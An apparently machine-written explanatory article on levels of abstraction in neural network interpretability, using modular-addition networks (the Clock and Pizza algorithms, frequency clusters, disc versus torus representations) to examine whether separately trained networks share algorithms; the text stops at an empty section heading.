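# The level of abstraction in neural network interpretability: neurons, neuron clusters and whole networks

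## What are the levels at which a neural network can be described?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions. Engineers lay out many simple arithmetic units, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers that connect them, example by example, until the outputs are good. The trained network can translate Greek or add two numbers without anyone knowing how it does so. Interpretability research tries to find out by looking inside the network.

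Anyone who has a neural network's file can read every number in it and could, with enough time, write the whole network out as one formula. Millière and Buckner observe in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that such a formula would be complete but useless as an explanation of what the network does in a given case. An explanation has to leave something out. Choosing a level of abstraction means choosing how much low-level detail to drop and what to treat as the basic unit, so two researchers who choose differently can study the same network and produce accounts that do not match.

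### The parts of a network

Descriptions of a neural network usually start with the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds up the results, often together with a constant. This sum is the neuron's preactivation. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and the result is its activation. One popular function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of neurons would amount to a single weighted sum.

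A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs and operate in parallel, and a network made of such layers is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The transformers used in today's language models combine MLP layers with attention, a mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. Attention scores pairs of positions for relevance, then gives each position a blend of information from the others, weighted by those scores. An embedding first turns each input word or number into a list of values. The network's final output is a score for every possible answer, called a logit, and the answer with the highest logit is selected.

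In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer with all of these parts: an embedding of 128 values, one attention layer with four heads (copies of the mechanism that work in parallel), one MLP layer of 512 neurons, and 113 logits. Sizes like these are hyperparameters, which researchers choose before training. Other hyperparameters include the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights, and the weight decay, which pulls the weights steadily towards zero. The weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds, and each run produced a network with the same layout and task but different weights.

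### Three sizes of unit

A toy network, invented for illustration, is enough to separate the levels. It receives two numbers x and y, neither of them negative, and has three neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x − y)

h₂ = ReLU(y − x)

h₃ = ReLU(x + y)

output = ½(h₁ + h₂ + h₃)

For the inputs 7 and 3, the preactivations are 4, −4 and 10, the activations are 4, 0 and 10, and the output is 7. Swapping the inputs gives the same output.

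At the level of single neurons, h₁ measures how far x exceeds y, h₂ measures how far y exceeds x, and h₃ measures their total. These descriptions are correct, but a reader could know all of them without noticing what the network computes. h₁ and h₂ have the same weights with the signs reversed, so they can be grouped into a neuron cluster, a set of neurons that researchers study as one object because they share a property. One of the two is always zero, and their sum is the gap between x and y, regardless of which is larger. A whole-network description covers everything at once. The network finds the midpoint of the two numbers, then adds half the gap to get the larger one.

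Training the network again with other settings could produce different neurons. One possible network has four neurons, two of which each compute ReLU(½x − ½y), half of h₁. No single neuron corresponds to h₁, but the cluster still adds up to the gap, and the account of the midpoint still holds. Another possible network has only two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(y − x), and outputs their sum, which is x plus any amount by which y exceeds it. Its answers are the same as before, but no part of it computes the gap. When x is 7, its activations are 7 and 0 whether y is 3 or 5.

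### Features and circuits

Useful units need not be neurons or groups of neurons. The activations 4, 0 and 10 mark a point in a space with one axis for each neuron, and the gap between x and y corresponds to the direction that runs equally along the first two axes. Researchers call a direction a feature when they take it to represent one concept. The concept can be concrete or abstract. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, give as examples an edge in an image, the Golden Gate Bridge, and gender bias.

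Features matter because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the directions for different concepts overlap. If so, individual neurons will often lack a single meaning. To recover the overlapping concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, caution that this method assumes that concepts combine by addition and that few are active at a time. They add that its results still need resource-intensive causal checks.

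A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers believe carries out some task. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) complain that the term can cover anything from a small neuron cluster to nearly the entire network, which makes circuit studies hard to compare.

### A part in full or the whole in outline

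After choosing a unit, a researcher must still decide how to simplify the network. The essay *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* distinguishes two ways, which it compares to a chapter and a summary of a book. A chapter gives the exact text of one part and leaves the rest of the book entirely open, while a summary describes the whole book without fixing the wording anywhere. Research on networks divides the same way. One well-known study of GPT-2 small, an early language model, is like a chapter because it examined a few components in great detail to explain how the model handles one narrow kind of sentence. The common account of image-recognition networks, in which early layers detect edges and curves and later layers assemble them into objects, is like a summary.

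The quality of a summary depends on how closely it fits, but it is hard to say in general how close the fit must be. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, gives the example of an adding machine that makes errors. Calling the machine an adder does no harm if the errors begin only at some astronomically large number, but it is wrong if they begin above 7. A reader's comment on the essay adds that a high-level model of a network also has a domain of validity, so an account of the whole network may describe it only on some of its inputs. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard, which requires that changes to the parts of a description have the same effects as matching changes to the network.

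The two ways of simplifying produce the same explanation if the explained part grows to include the whole network, or if the outline becomes detailed enough to include every component. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* gives modular addition, a small arithmetic task, as a case where this has more or less happened.

### Marr's three levels

In cognitive science, "level" has an older meaning that is easily confused with the levels of neurons, clusters and networks. In the book *Vision*, David Marr (1982) argued that to understand an information-processing machine completely, one must know what it computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm. Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It computes addition because addition fits rules that shoppers already accept: buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the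 goods does not change the bill. Its algorithm may be to add the rightmost digits first and carry, as children learn to do in school. Wheels, transistors or a child with a pencil can all carry out this algorithm. Marr described these levels as "coupled, but only loosely", since each leaves many options open at the others.

Marr's "what", algorithm and hardware levels do not correspond to the whole network, clusters and neurons. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, whereas a whole and its parts are at different levels of organisation. McClamrock concludes that Marr's levels are kinds of question, all of which can be asked about components of any size. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, makes the same point about computers. A processor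 contains arithmetic units, which contain logic circuits, which contain gates, and at each stage one can ask what the component computes, by what algorithm, and how it is built.

The toy network has an answer for every combination.

| Unit | What does it compute? | By what method? | In what hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron h₁ | How far x exceeds y | Subtract, then replace a negative result with zero | Weights 1 and −1, followed by ReLU |
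| Cluster h₁, h₂ | The gap between x and y | Add the two excesses, one of which is always zero | Two neurons with opposite weights |
| Whole network | The larger of x and y | Start at the midpoint and go up by half the gap | Three neurons and three output weights of ½ |

The "hardware" in the last column is also software, since the weights are stored in a chip's memory. McClamrock allows for this, since in his account another program may implement an algorithm.

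He et al. apply Marr's levels to interpretability, using claims about grammar as examples. A claim about what a model computes is that it can complete sentences grammatically. A claim about its algorithm is that it locates the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. A claim about implementation is that a certain set of neurons encodes singular and plural. He et al. judge that most of the research has been at the level of implementation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also uses Marr's levels as a rough way to sort explanations of language models.

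*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* disputes that the division between algorithm and implementation is clean. It argues that not every algorithm runs on every machine, so one has to study the machine before one can say which algorithm it follows. That is a fair point about how research must proceed, but it does not make the algorithm redundant. Bechtel and Shagrir reply to a similar worry with an example from cell biology. Two components that each suppress the other can form a switch that takes a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal has fallen well below that strength. The pattern gives this result under a broad range of conditions, whatever the two components are, which a list of the molecules in one cell would not reveal.

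### What counts as the same

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks develop the same internal structure. If it holds, explaining one network helps explain many others. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that if it fails, there is little hope of finding common patterns across starting weights, architectures and data, and researchers may have to start over with each large model.

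McCracken and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely said whether they expect different networks to have the same neurons, features, circuits or algorithms. Even in the toy case, two networks can match at one of these levels and differ at another. The three-neuron and four-neuron networks differ in their neurons, yet both contain a feature for the gap and use the midpoint algorithm. The three-neuron and two-neuron networks have exactly one neuron in common, ReLU(y − x), and use different algorithms. Whether two networks share neurons therefore does not establish whether they use the same algorithm.

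A description can also be too coarse. All three toy networks return the larger number, so at a coarse enough level they are "the same", but any networks that pass the same test are the same in this sense without necessarily working the same way inside. A universality claim is useful only if it is coarse enough to remain true when the network is retrained and specific enough that it could have been false.

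### Modular addition as a test case

The fullest evidence on this question comes from networks that do modular addition, also called clock arithmetic. Such a network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and must return (a + b) mod n, the remainder after dividing their sum by n. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use n = 59, so for 40 and 30 the correct answer is 70 − 59 = 11.

Researchers can test a claim about a neuron on every possible input to this task, because there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 of them when n = 59. Nobody can do this for a language model. The mathematics is also old and well understood, so researchers can recognise a method when a network contains one. The task is still not too easy, because no weighted sum of the inputs solves it and the network has to use its nonlinear neurons.

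Networks trained on modular addition tend to develop neurons whose values rise and fall in waves. This suits the task, because a wave that repeats a whole number of times over the inputs 0 to n − 1 joins up with itself, just as 58 sits next to 0 on a 59-hour clock. The number of repeats is the wave's frequency, f. Its phase, φ, is the amount by which the wave is shifted. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues define a simple neuron as one whose preactivation is a wave in a plus a wave of the same frequency in b:

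N(a, b) = cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

The three numbers f, φ₁ and φ₂ thus replace a table of 3,481 preactivations. If both phases are zero, the preactivation reaches its maximum of 2 when a and b are both 0. It falls below zero when both inputs are near the trough of the wave, and ReLU then sets the neuron's output to zero.

To find a neuron's frequency, researchers write its values for all pairs (a, b) into an n-by-n table and apply a discrete Fourier transform, which measures how much of each possible wave the table contains:

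F(k, l) = Σ N(a, b) · e^(−2πi(ka + lb)/n), summed over all a and b

A large entry at (k, l) means the table contains a strong wave that repeats k times as a runs through its values and l times as b does. For an exactly simple neuron, only the entries at (±f, 0) and (0, ±f) are nonzero, so they show its frequency f. A real neuron only approximates this pattern, and its largest entries give its main frequency. Frequencies f and n − f produce the same cosine on whole numbers, so for n = 59 there are only 29 distinct nonzero frequencies. Neurons with the same main frequency go into the same cluster.

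The main network of Nanda and colleagues, which adds modulo 113, relies almost entirely on five frequencies. The cluster for frequency 14, for instance, has 44 neurons. A formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in activation for 433 of the network's 512 neurons. (The formula also allows products of waves in a and b.) The other 79 neurons fit less well, and a description in terms of frequency clusters leaves out whatever is peculiar to them.

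Any two networks that get every sum right compute the same function, so they agree at Marr's computational level. Researchers disagree about whether they also share an algorithm. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks trained on the same sums can use different algorithms, while McCracken and colleagues hold that a single abstract algorithm unites them. McCracken and colleagues call it a computational-level solution in Marr's sense, but by Marr's own definitions a method for reaching the answer belongs to the level of representation and algorithm. This correction makes their finding more significant, because accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a shared method. The two groups trained similar networks on the same task but described them at different levels, which raises the question of which level of explanation carries over from one network to others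 trained on the same task.

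## Why did networks trained on the same sums seem to use different algorithms?

The earliest detailed study of a network that does modular addition suggested that there was only one method. Nanda and colleagues called it Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues renamed it the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, where they reported a second method, the Pizza. Around the same time, theorists working with simpler networks found solutions that use far more frequencies than either method.

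### The Clock: adding angles

An ordinary clock adds hours modulo 12. At 10 o'clock the hour hand has turned 10 steps of 30 degrees, and three hours later it has turned 13 steps and points to 1. The Clock algorithm works the same way. For a frequency f, the embedding places the number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πf/n is the angle of one step. At higher frequencies the steps are longer. With n = 59 and f = 17, each step is about 104 degrees, and the 59 numbers go around the circle 17 times before they return to the start.

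The network has to add the angles wa and wb, but it has only their cosines and sines. Two textbook identities are enough:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Every term multiplies a value from a by a value from b, which no weighted sum can do. Attention can do it approximately, because it multiplies information by weights that themselves depend on the inputs. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, two of the four attention heads compute products of this kind, and the MLP layer completes the calculation. The output weights then score each candidate answer c:

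cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, this step needs only a weighted sum. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise.

A single frequency leaves close rivals. With n = 113 and f = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves removes it. An answer that is off by 16 does well on both waves, and frequency 52 brings it down. The main network adds waves at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each with its own strength α:

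logit(c) ≈ Σ α_f · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), summed over the five frequencies

This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. A good fit does not prove that the network relies on the waves, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a network and measure the effect on its loss, the error that training reduces. Replacing the activations of the 433 well-fitted neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised it sharply. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the part of the network that the Clock account leaves out was slightly harming its performance. The waves travel from the MLP layer to the logits along ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than giving every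 answer equal odds.

The networks from the other four seeds each had three or four important frequencies, and the same kind of ablation gave the same result. Nanda and colleagues also varied the depth, the modulus and the amount of training data. They concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and learned the task used some variant of this algorithm. The fit was uneven, and in one network with only two key frequencies, the waves explained just 64% of the variation in the logits. Even so, the algorithm appeared to be universal, although the frequencies differed between networks.

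### The Pizza: averaging points

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with n = 59 and held the attention weights constant in some of them. Those networks still learned the task, even though constant attention only adds the embeddings of a and b and so cannot compute the products that the Clock needs.

The Pizza begins with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two input points:

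midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices, hence the name. The factor in front depends on the difference between a and b and sets the midpoint's position along the line. It can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the far side of the centre, so the network has to treat both ends of a line alike.

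Absolute values do this, and ReLU neurons produce them easily, as the toy network's pair of opposite neurons did for the gap between x and y. The network also has to turn the half-angle w(a + b)/2 into the full angle, and for this it can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The resulting logits differ from the Clock's by one factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

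That factor is the Pizza's weakness because it is zero when a and b lie opposite each other. Their midpoint is then the centre of the circle, and every candidate answer gets the same score. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 make 8 while 2 and 8 make 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint. When n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause nearly the same problem. With n = 59 and f = 1, two numbers that are 29 apart have a midpoint less than 3% of the way from the centre to the rim.

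The Pizza therefore needs several frequencies, because each circle gives almost no signal for some pairs of numbers and another circle must cover them. The Clock does not have this problem. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely had main circles at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Numbers that are 26 apart are almost opposite on the frequency-17 circle, where the factor is about 0.03, but the factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. When the researchers kept only the strongest circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and with all three it got 91.4%. Adding three weaker circles, which work best on the pairs that the main ones handle worst, raised this to 100%. A Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

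This network's logits supported the new account. When one circle was isolated, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

### Two measures for sorting networks

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The list of responses for each embedding is its gradient, and the measure is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The Pizza adds the embeddings first, so a small change to either has the same effect and the gradients match. The Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b, and the gradients can differ. The Pizza network scored 0.99 and the Clock network 0.33.

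Distance irrelevance looks for the Pizza's extra factor in the logits of correct answers. It sorts the input pairs by the difference a − b and compares two spreads, both measured as standard deviations:

distance irrelevance = average spread among pairs with the same difference ÷ spread among all pairs

The result is 0 if the difference alone determines how strongly the network favours the right answer. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treated values below 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and relied on this measure when the two measures disagreed. Neither measure involves examining the neurons between the embedding and the logits, so two networks could score differently and still have similar neurons.

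The researchers then trained many transformers with a hyperparameter that blends constant attention with ordinary attention. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly scored as Pizzas and those with a lot as Clocks, and wider networks needed more of it to score as Clocks. But after several tries, the researchers also trained a very wide network with full ordinary attention that scored as a Pizza on both measures. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers had embeddings close enough to circles to be included in the comparison. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

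Zhong and colleagues saw scores change gradually between the two types and inferred that some networks were "possibly hybrid", with the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. They directly showed only several Pizzas running in parallel, and a Pizza-like pattern that appeared early in the training of a network with ordinary attention and then faded. Later papers often go further and credit the study with showing that both circuits can coexist in one network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), for instance, treats parallel algorithms as established.

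### Networks that use every frequency

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) studied a network with no attention and no trained embedding. (Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorised its training examples.) Each input number is a one-hot list, which has a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else. The single hidden layer squares its preactivations instead of applying ReLU.

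Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task. Each neuron is a simple neuron with preactivation cos A + cos B, where A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂. Squaring it produces the product that the Clock gets from attention:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Only cos(A + B) contains the sum of the inputs. If the neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂), the phases cancel in that term and leave a wave that depends on a + b − c and peaks at the right answer in every neuron. The other terms keep their random phases and largely cancel when the network adds the outputs of many neurons. When all the frequencies are present, the remaining waves add up to a single spike at the right answer. Two standard training methods produced nearly the same weights, and extra neurons only added copies of existing frequencies with new phases.

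In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues explained why training should end there. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one. They proved that, for a fixed overall size of the weights, any network of this type with the largest possible margin has exactly one frequency in each neuron and uses every frequency at least once. The number of frequencies is n/2 rounded down, which gives 56 for n = 113. The proof covers networks with squared activations and at least 4(n − 1) neurons, where n is an odd prime, and it uses one particular measure of the size of the weights. Networks trained under those conditions came close to the predicted margin, while neurons in a ReLU network were only nearly limited to one frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024)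 extended the theorem to longer sums and found all 23 frequencies in a network that adds four numbers modulo 47.

Networks with trained embeddings usually use about three to eight frequencies. McCracken and colleagues later found that a one-hot MLP also dropped from ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies to a handful when they gave it either a trained embedding or a second hidden layer, so the gap does not come from attention. They could not say why these changes reduced the number. The learning rule, which turns errors into weight changes, also matters. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with one alternative rule spread their dependence over more frequencies than networks trained with the reference rule.

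### The same wave in a different order

The number of frequencies is a real difference between networks. A neuron-by-neuron comparison makes the choice of frequencies look more important than it is. One of Nanda and colleagues' other seeds produced a network with frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31. Their main network uses none of these, so a researcher who looked for matching neurons in the two networks would find none.

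For example, with n = 59, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed a group of neurons with frequency 17 in one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks and a group with frequency 21 in one of their Clock networks. For the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, a cosine of frequency 17 takes the values 1, −0.24, −0.89 and 0.66, and one of frequency 21 takes the values 1, −0.62, −0.24 and 0.91. Over all 59 inputs, the correlation between the two cosines is exactly zero.

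McCracken and colleagues remove this difference by reordering the inputs. For each frequency f, they find the step size d for which f × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The step is 7 for frequency 17, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1, and 45 for frequency 21, because 21 × 45 = 945 = 16 × 59 + 1. They then order the inputs by counting around the 59-hour clock in steps of d instead of 1.

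| Place in the new order | Input for frequency 17 (steps of 7) | Input for frequency 21 (steps of 45) | Value of both cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 7 | 45 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 14 | 31 | 0.977 |
| 3 | 21 | 17 | 0.949 |
| 4 | 28 | 3 | 0.911 |

The match continues through all 59 places. At place t the input is dt, and fd is one more than a multiple of n, so

cos(2πf · dt/n) = cos(2πt/n)

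Both neurons now follow the same wave of frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues call this remapping. If f and n have a common factor, they first divide both by their greatest common factor, then look for d. For example, with n = 66 and f = 11, the wave has only six distinct positions, and inputs that differ by 6 share a position.

Remapping reorders a neuron's inputs by multiplying every number by d. This preserves addition, because ds + dt = d(s + t), so the reordered neuron still belongs to a network that does modular addition. For n = 59 there are only 58 such reorderings, whereas a free choice of order could make many unrelated neurons look alike.

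Remapping leaves the phases unchanged and works on only one frequency at a time. Steps of 7 turn frequency 17 into frequency 1, but they also turn frequency 3 into frequency 21, so no single reordering makes a whole network look like one wave. Remapping also doesn't show whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm.

Modular multiplication is a later example of how much the order of the numbers matters. Earlier work had found that networks trained on this task need all the frequencies, which made their method look unlike the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the methods looked different because the numbers were analysed in their usual order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so the numbers can be listed by exponent instead. To multiply 2 by 6, which are 3² and 3³, one adds the exponents and gets 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. When the numbers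 are ordered by exponent, the embedding needs few frequencies and the neurons form clear frequency clusters.

### The dispute in 2024

In 2024, before these explanations of the neurons, the findings looked like a counterexample to universality, because networks with one-hot inputs used every frequency, transformers used a few, and changing the hyperparameters seemed to swap one circuit for another. McCracken and colleagues recall that the hypothesis "appeared untenable" by then. Other researchers built on the division between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) assumed that its networks used trigonometric identities because they had attention, although Zhong and colleagues had already found the Pizza algorithm in a network with full attention.

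The counterexample contradicted only some versions of universality. Nanda and colleagues had already ruled out the version in which all networks learn the same frequencies, by training networks from different random seeds. The Clock and the Pizza challenged the more abstract claim that networks calculate the same intermediate quantities, because the Clock algorithm adds angles and the Pizza algorithm averages points. Both results are compatible with the even more abstract claim that networks compare candidate answers by adding up waves in a + b − c. Morwani and colleagues had noted in 2023 that this principle allows several algorithms, all built from the same kind of wave.

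McCracken and colleagues then proposed a common algorithm, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues directly challenged the division between Clock and Pizza. They observed that researchers had reverse-engineered many individual circuits but had seldom compared the representations systematically. When they compared the representations of whole groups of neurons, they found that the supposed Clock networks had the same disc as the Pizza networks.

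## What appears when neurons that share a frequency are studied as a group?

In a modular-addition network, a single neuron's response to its inputs is a wave with one frequency. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied the shape formed by the combined responses of all the neurons that share a frequency. Their study, released in December 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares four kinds of network, all trained with n = 59.

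| Network | What the first MLP layer receives |
|---|---|
| MLP-Add | The sum of the embeddings of a and b |
| Attention 0.0 | The output of constant attention, as in the Pizza networks |
| Attention 1.0 | The output of ordinary attention, as in the Clock networks |
| MLP-Concat | The two embeddings side by side, with separate weights for each |

### From a list of neurons to a cloud of points

The researchers sort the neurons into clusters by main frequency, using a Fourier transform of each neuron's 59-by-59 table of preactivations. They then unroll each table into a column and set the columns of a cluster side by side. A cluster of 40 neurons gives a matrix with 3,481 rows and 40 columns.

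Each column describes one neuron, and each row lists all 40 neurons' responses to one input pair. Each row is therefore a point in 40-dimensional space, and the rows together form a cloud of 3,481 points. The cluster hardly distinguishes pairs whose points lie close together, which is hard to see from any one column.

Sorting neurons by main frequency ignores any weaker waves they contain. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each architecture at each of four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons, and found that secondary frequencies became rarer as the networks got wider. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, showed that training does not always drive a network with only one neuron to a single frequency. Clean frequency clusters are therefore typical of wide networks, but training on modular addition does not guarantee them.

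### Why the phases decide the shape

Let θa = 2πfa/n be the angle of the number a on the cluster's circle, and θb the angle of b. The preactivation of a simple neuron is then cos(θa + φ₁) + cos(θb + φ₂). A textbook identity expands it:

cos φ₁·cos θa − sin φ₁·sin θa + cos φ₂·cos θb − sin φ₂·sin θb

Each neuron's phases are constant, so every neuron in the cluster computes a sum of the same four numbers, with its own weights: cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. The cloud therefore has at most four dimensions, however many neurons there are.

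A cluster generally needs all four numbers if it has at least four neurons and the two phases vary independently from neuron to neuron. The first two numbers give a point on one circle, and the last two give a point on another. All possible pairs of these points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

If each neuron's two phases are equal, φ₁ = φ₂ = φ, the terms pair up:

cos φ·(cos θa + cos θb) − sin φ·(sin θa + sin θb)

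Here every neuron depends on the same two numbers, and the cloud is flat. These numbers are the coordinates of the sum of the two circle points. The sum is twice the midpoint that the Pizza algorithm uses, so the cloud fills a disc. Swapping a and b does not move the point, so the 3,481 pairs occupy only 1,770 different places, whereas each pair has its own place on the torus.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues state the two cases as a theorem. As long as the phases are spread continuously around the circle, equal phases give a matrix of rank 2 and independent phases give a matrix of rank 4. The torus can also be projected onto the disc by adding cos θa to cos θb and sin θa to sin θb.

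A second identity shows what the cluster loses in the flattening. It turns the same preactivation into a product:

2·cos((θa + θb + φ₁ + φ₂)/2) · cos((θa − θb + φ₁ − φ₂)/2)

The first cosine carries information about the sum. The second scales the first by an amount that depends on the difference between the inputs, and it reaches zero at one particular difference. When φ₁ = φ₂, that difference is half a turn for every neuron, so all the neurons in the cluster lose the information about the sum together. This is the Pizza's known weakness with opposite numbers. When the phases are independent, the zeros fall at different places for different neurons, so some neurons still carry the information when others don't.

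*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that this is enough to solve the task when n is an odd prime. It uses weights like Gromov's, in which the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, but with ReLU neurons and independent random phases. As the number of neurons grows, the probability of the right answer tends to 1. The proof uses hand-written weights, but training produces the same relation between phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) plots each trained neuron's output phase against the sum of its two input phases, and the points lie close to the diagonal. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives how this happens when a neuron has a single input phase φ. Training turns φ and the output phase ψ in opposite directions, with a force proportional to sin(2φ − ψ), until ψ equals 2φ.

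This matching of input to output does not determine whether a neuron's two input phases are the same. In MLP-Add they must be, because the network adds the embeddings before they reach any neuron, so the same weights act on a and b and produce the same wave for both. A disc in MLP-Add therefore follows from the design. MLP-Concat can learn different phases, and so can Attention 1.0 to some extent, which makes its clusters more informative.

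### Discs in the published Clock network

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of the Clock and the other as an example of the Pizza. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. In a cluster from each network, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

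The percentage alone does not distinguish a Pizza from a Clock. If the attention layer passed the neurons the sum of the two angles, their preactivations would be cos(θa + θb + φ), which also takes only two numbers to describe. But the cloud would then be a ring of 59 points, one for each possible answer. Both published networks instead show the pattern of a disc, in which the points also fill the interior and the neurons hardly respond to the pairs near the centre.

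Having 99% of the variation in the plane of the disc also limits how far a neuron's two phases can differ. If the gaps between them are positive as often as negative, the typical gap is at most about 11 degrees, or about two steps on a 59-hour clock.

Small phase gaps may still matter. With n = 59, the volume control has a size of 0.027 for the most nearly opposite numbers, and a phase gap of 11 degrees changes it to 0.12 or −0.07, depending on the direction. This might explain a result in *The Clock and the Pizza* that an exact disc does not. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. The accuracy of their Clock network, reduced in the same way, did not depend on the difference.

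### Where the neurons peak

To test more than two networks, the researchers recorded the input pair at which each neuron responds most strongly. A simple neuron peaks where both of its waves peak. After remapping, that point lies on the diagonal, where a = b, if the two waves have equal phases, and off it otherwise. Neurons that received the Clock's angle sum would respond equally to all 59 pairs with the same sum, so they would have no single peak and their recorded peaks would scatter.

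According to the main text, the study's results come from 703 networks with one hidden layer, drawn from the four architectures. But the appendix describes 703 networks of each architecture, which would make 2,812 in all. In either case, the peaks for MLP-Add lie on the diagonal, those for both attention types lie close to it, and those for MLP-Concat spread across the whole table.

The researchers compared these patterns using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This measure scores how close two points are, then averages the score over many pairs of points:

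MMD² = average closeness within pattern 1 + average closeness within pattern 2 − 2 × average closeness between the patterns

If both patterns come from the same distribution, a point is on average as close to points from the other pattern as to points from its own, and the result is about zero. The main text gives an MMD of 0.0237 between the two attention types. When the researchers used each neuron's centre of activation instead of its peak, the result was 0.0181. The appendix has slightly higher values for this comparison and also lists the others:

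| Networks compared | MMD of peaks | MMD of centres of activation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| MLP-Add and Attention 0.0 | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| MLP-Add and Attention 1.0 | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| MLP-Concat and Attention 1.0 | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| MLP-Concat and Attention 0.0 | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 0.261 |

Constant and ordinary attention resemble each other more than either resembles anything else, but they lead to slightly different phases. With samples of 20,000 points, even the smallest difference in the table is statistically significant (p = 0.008). The case for treating the two attention types as one mechanism therefore depends on how small the difference between them is.

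### Counting holes

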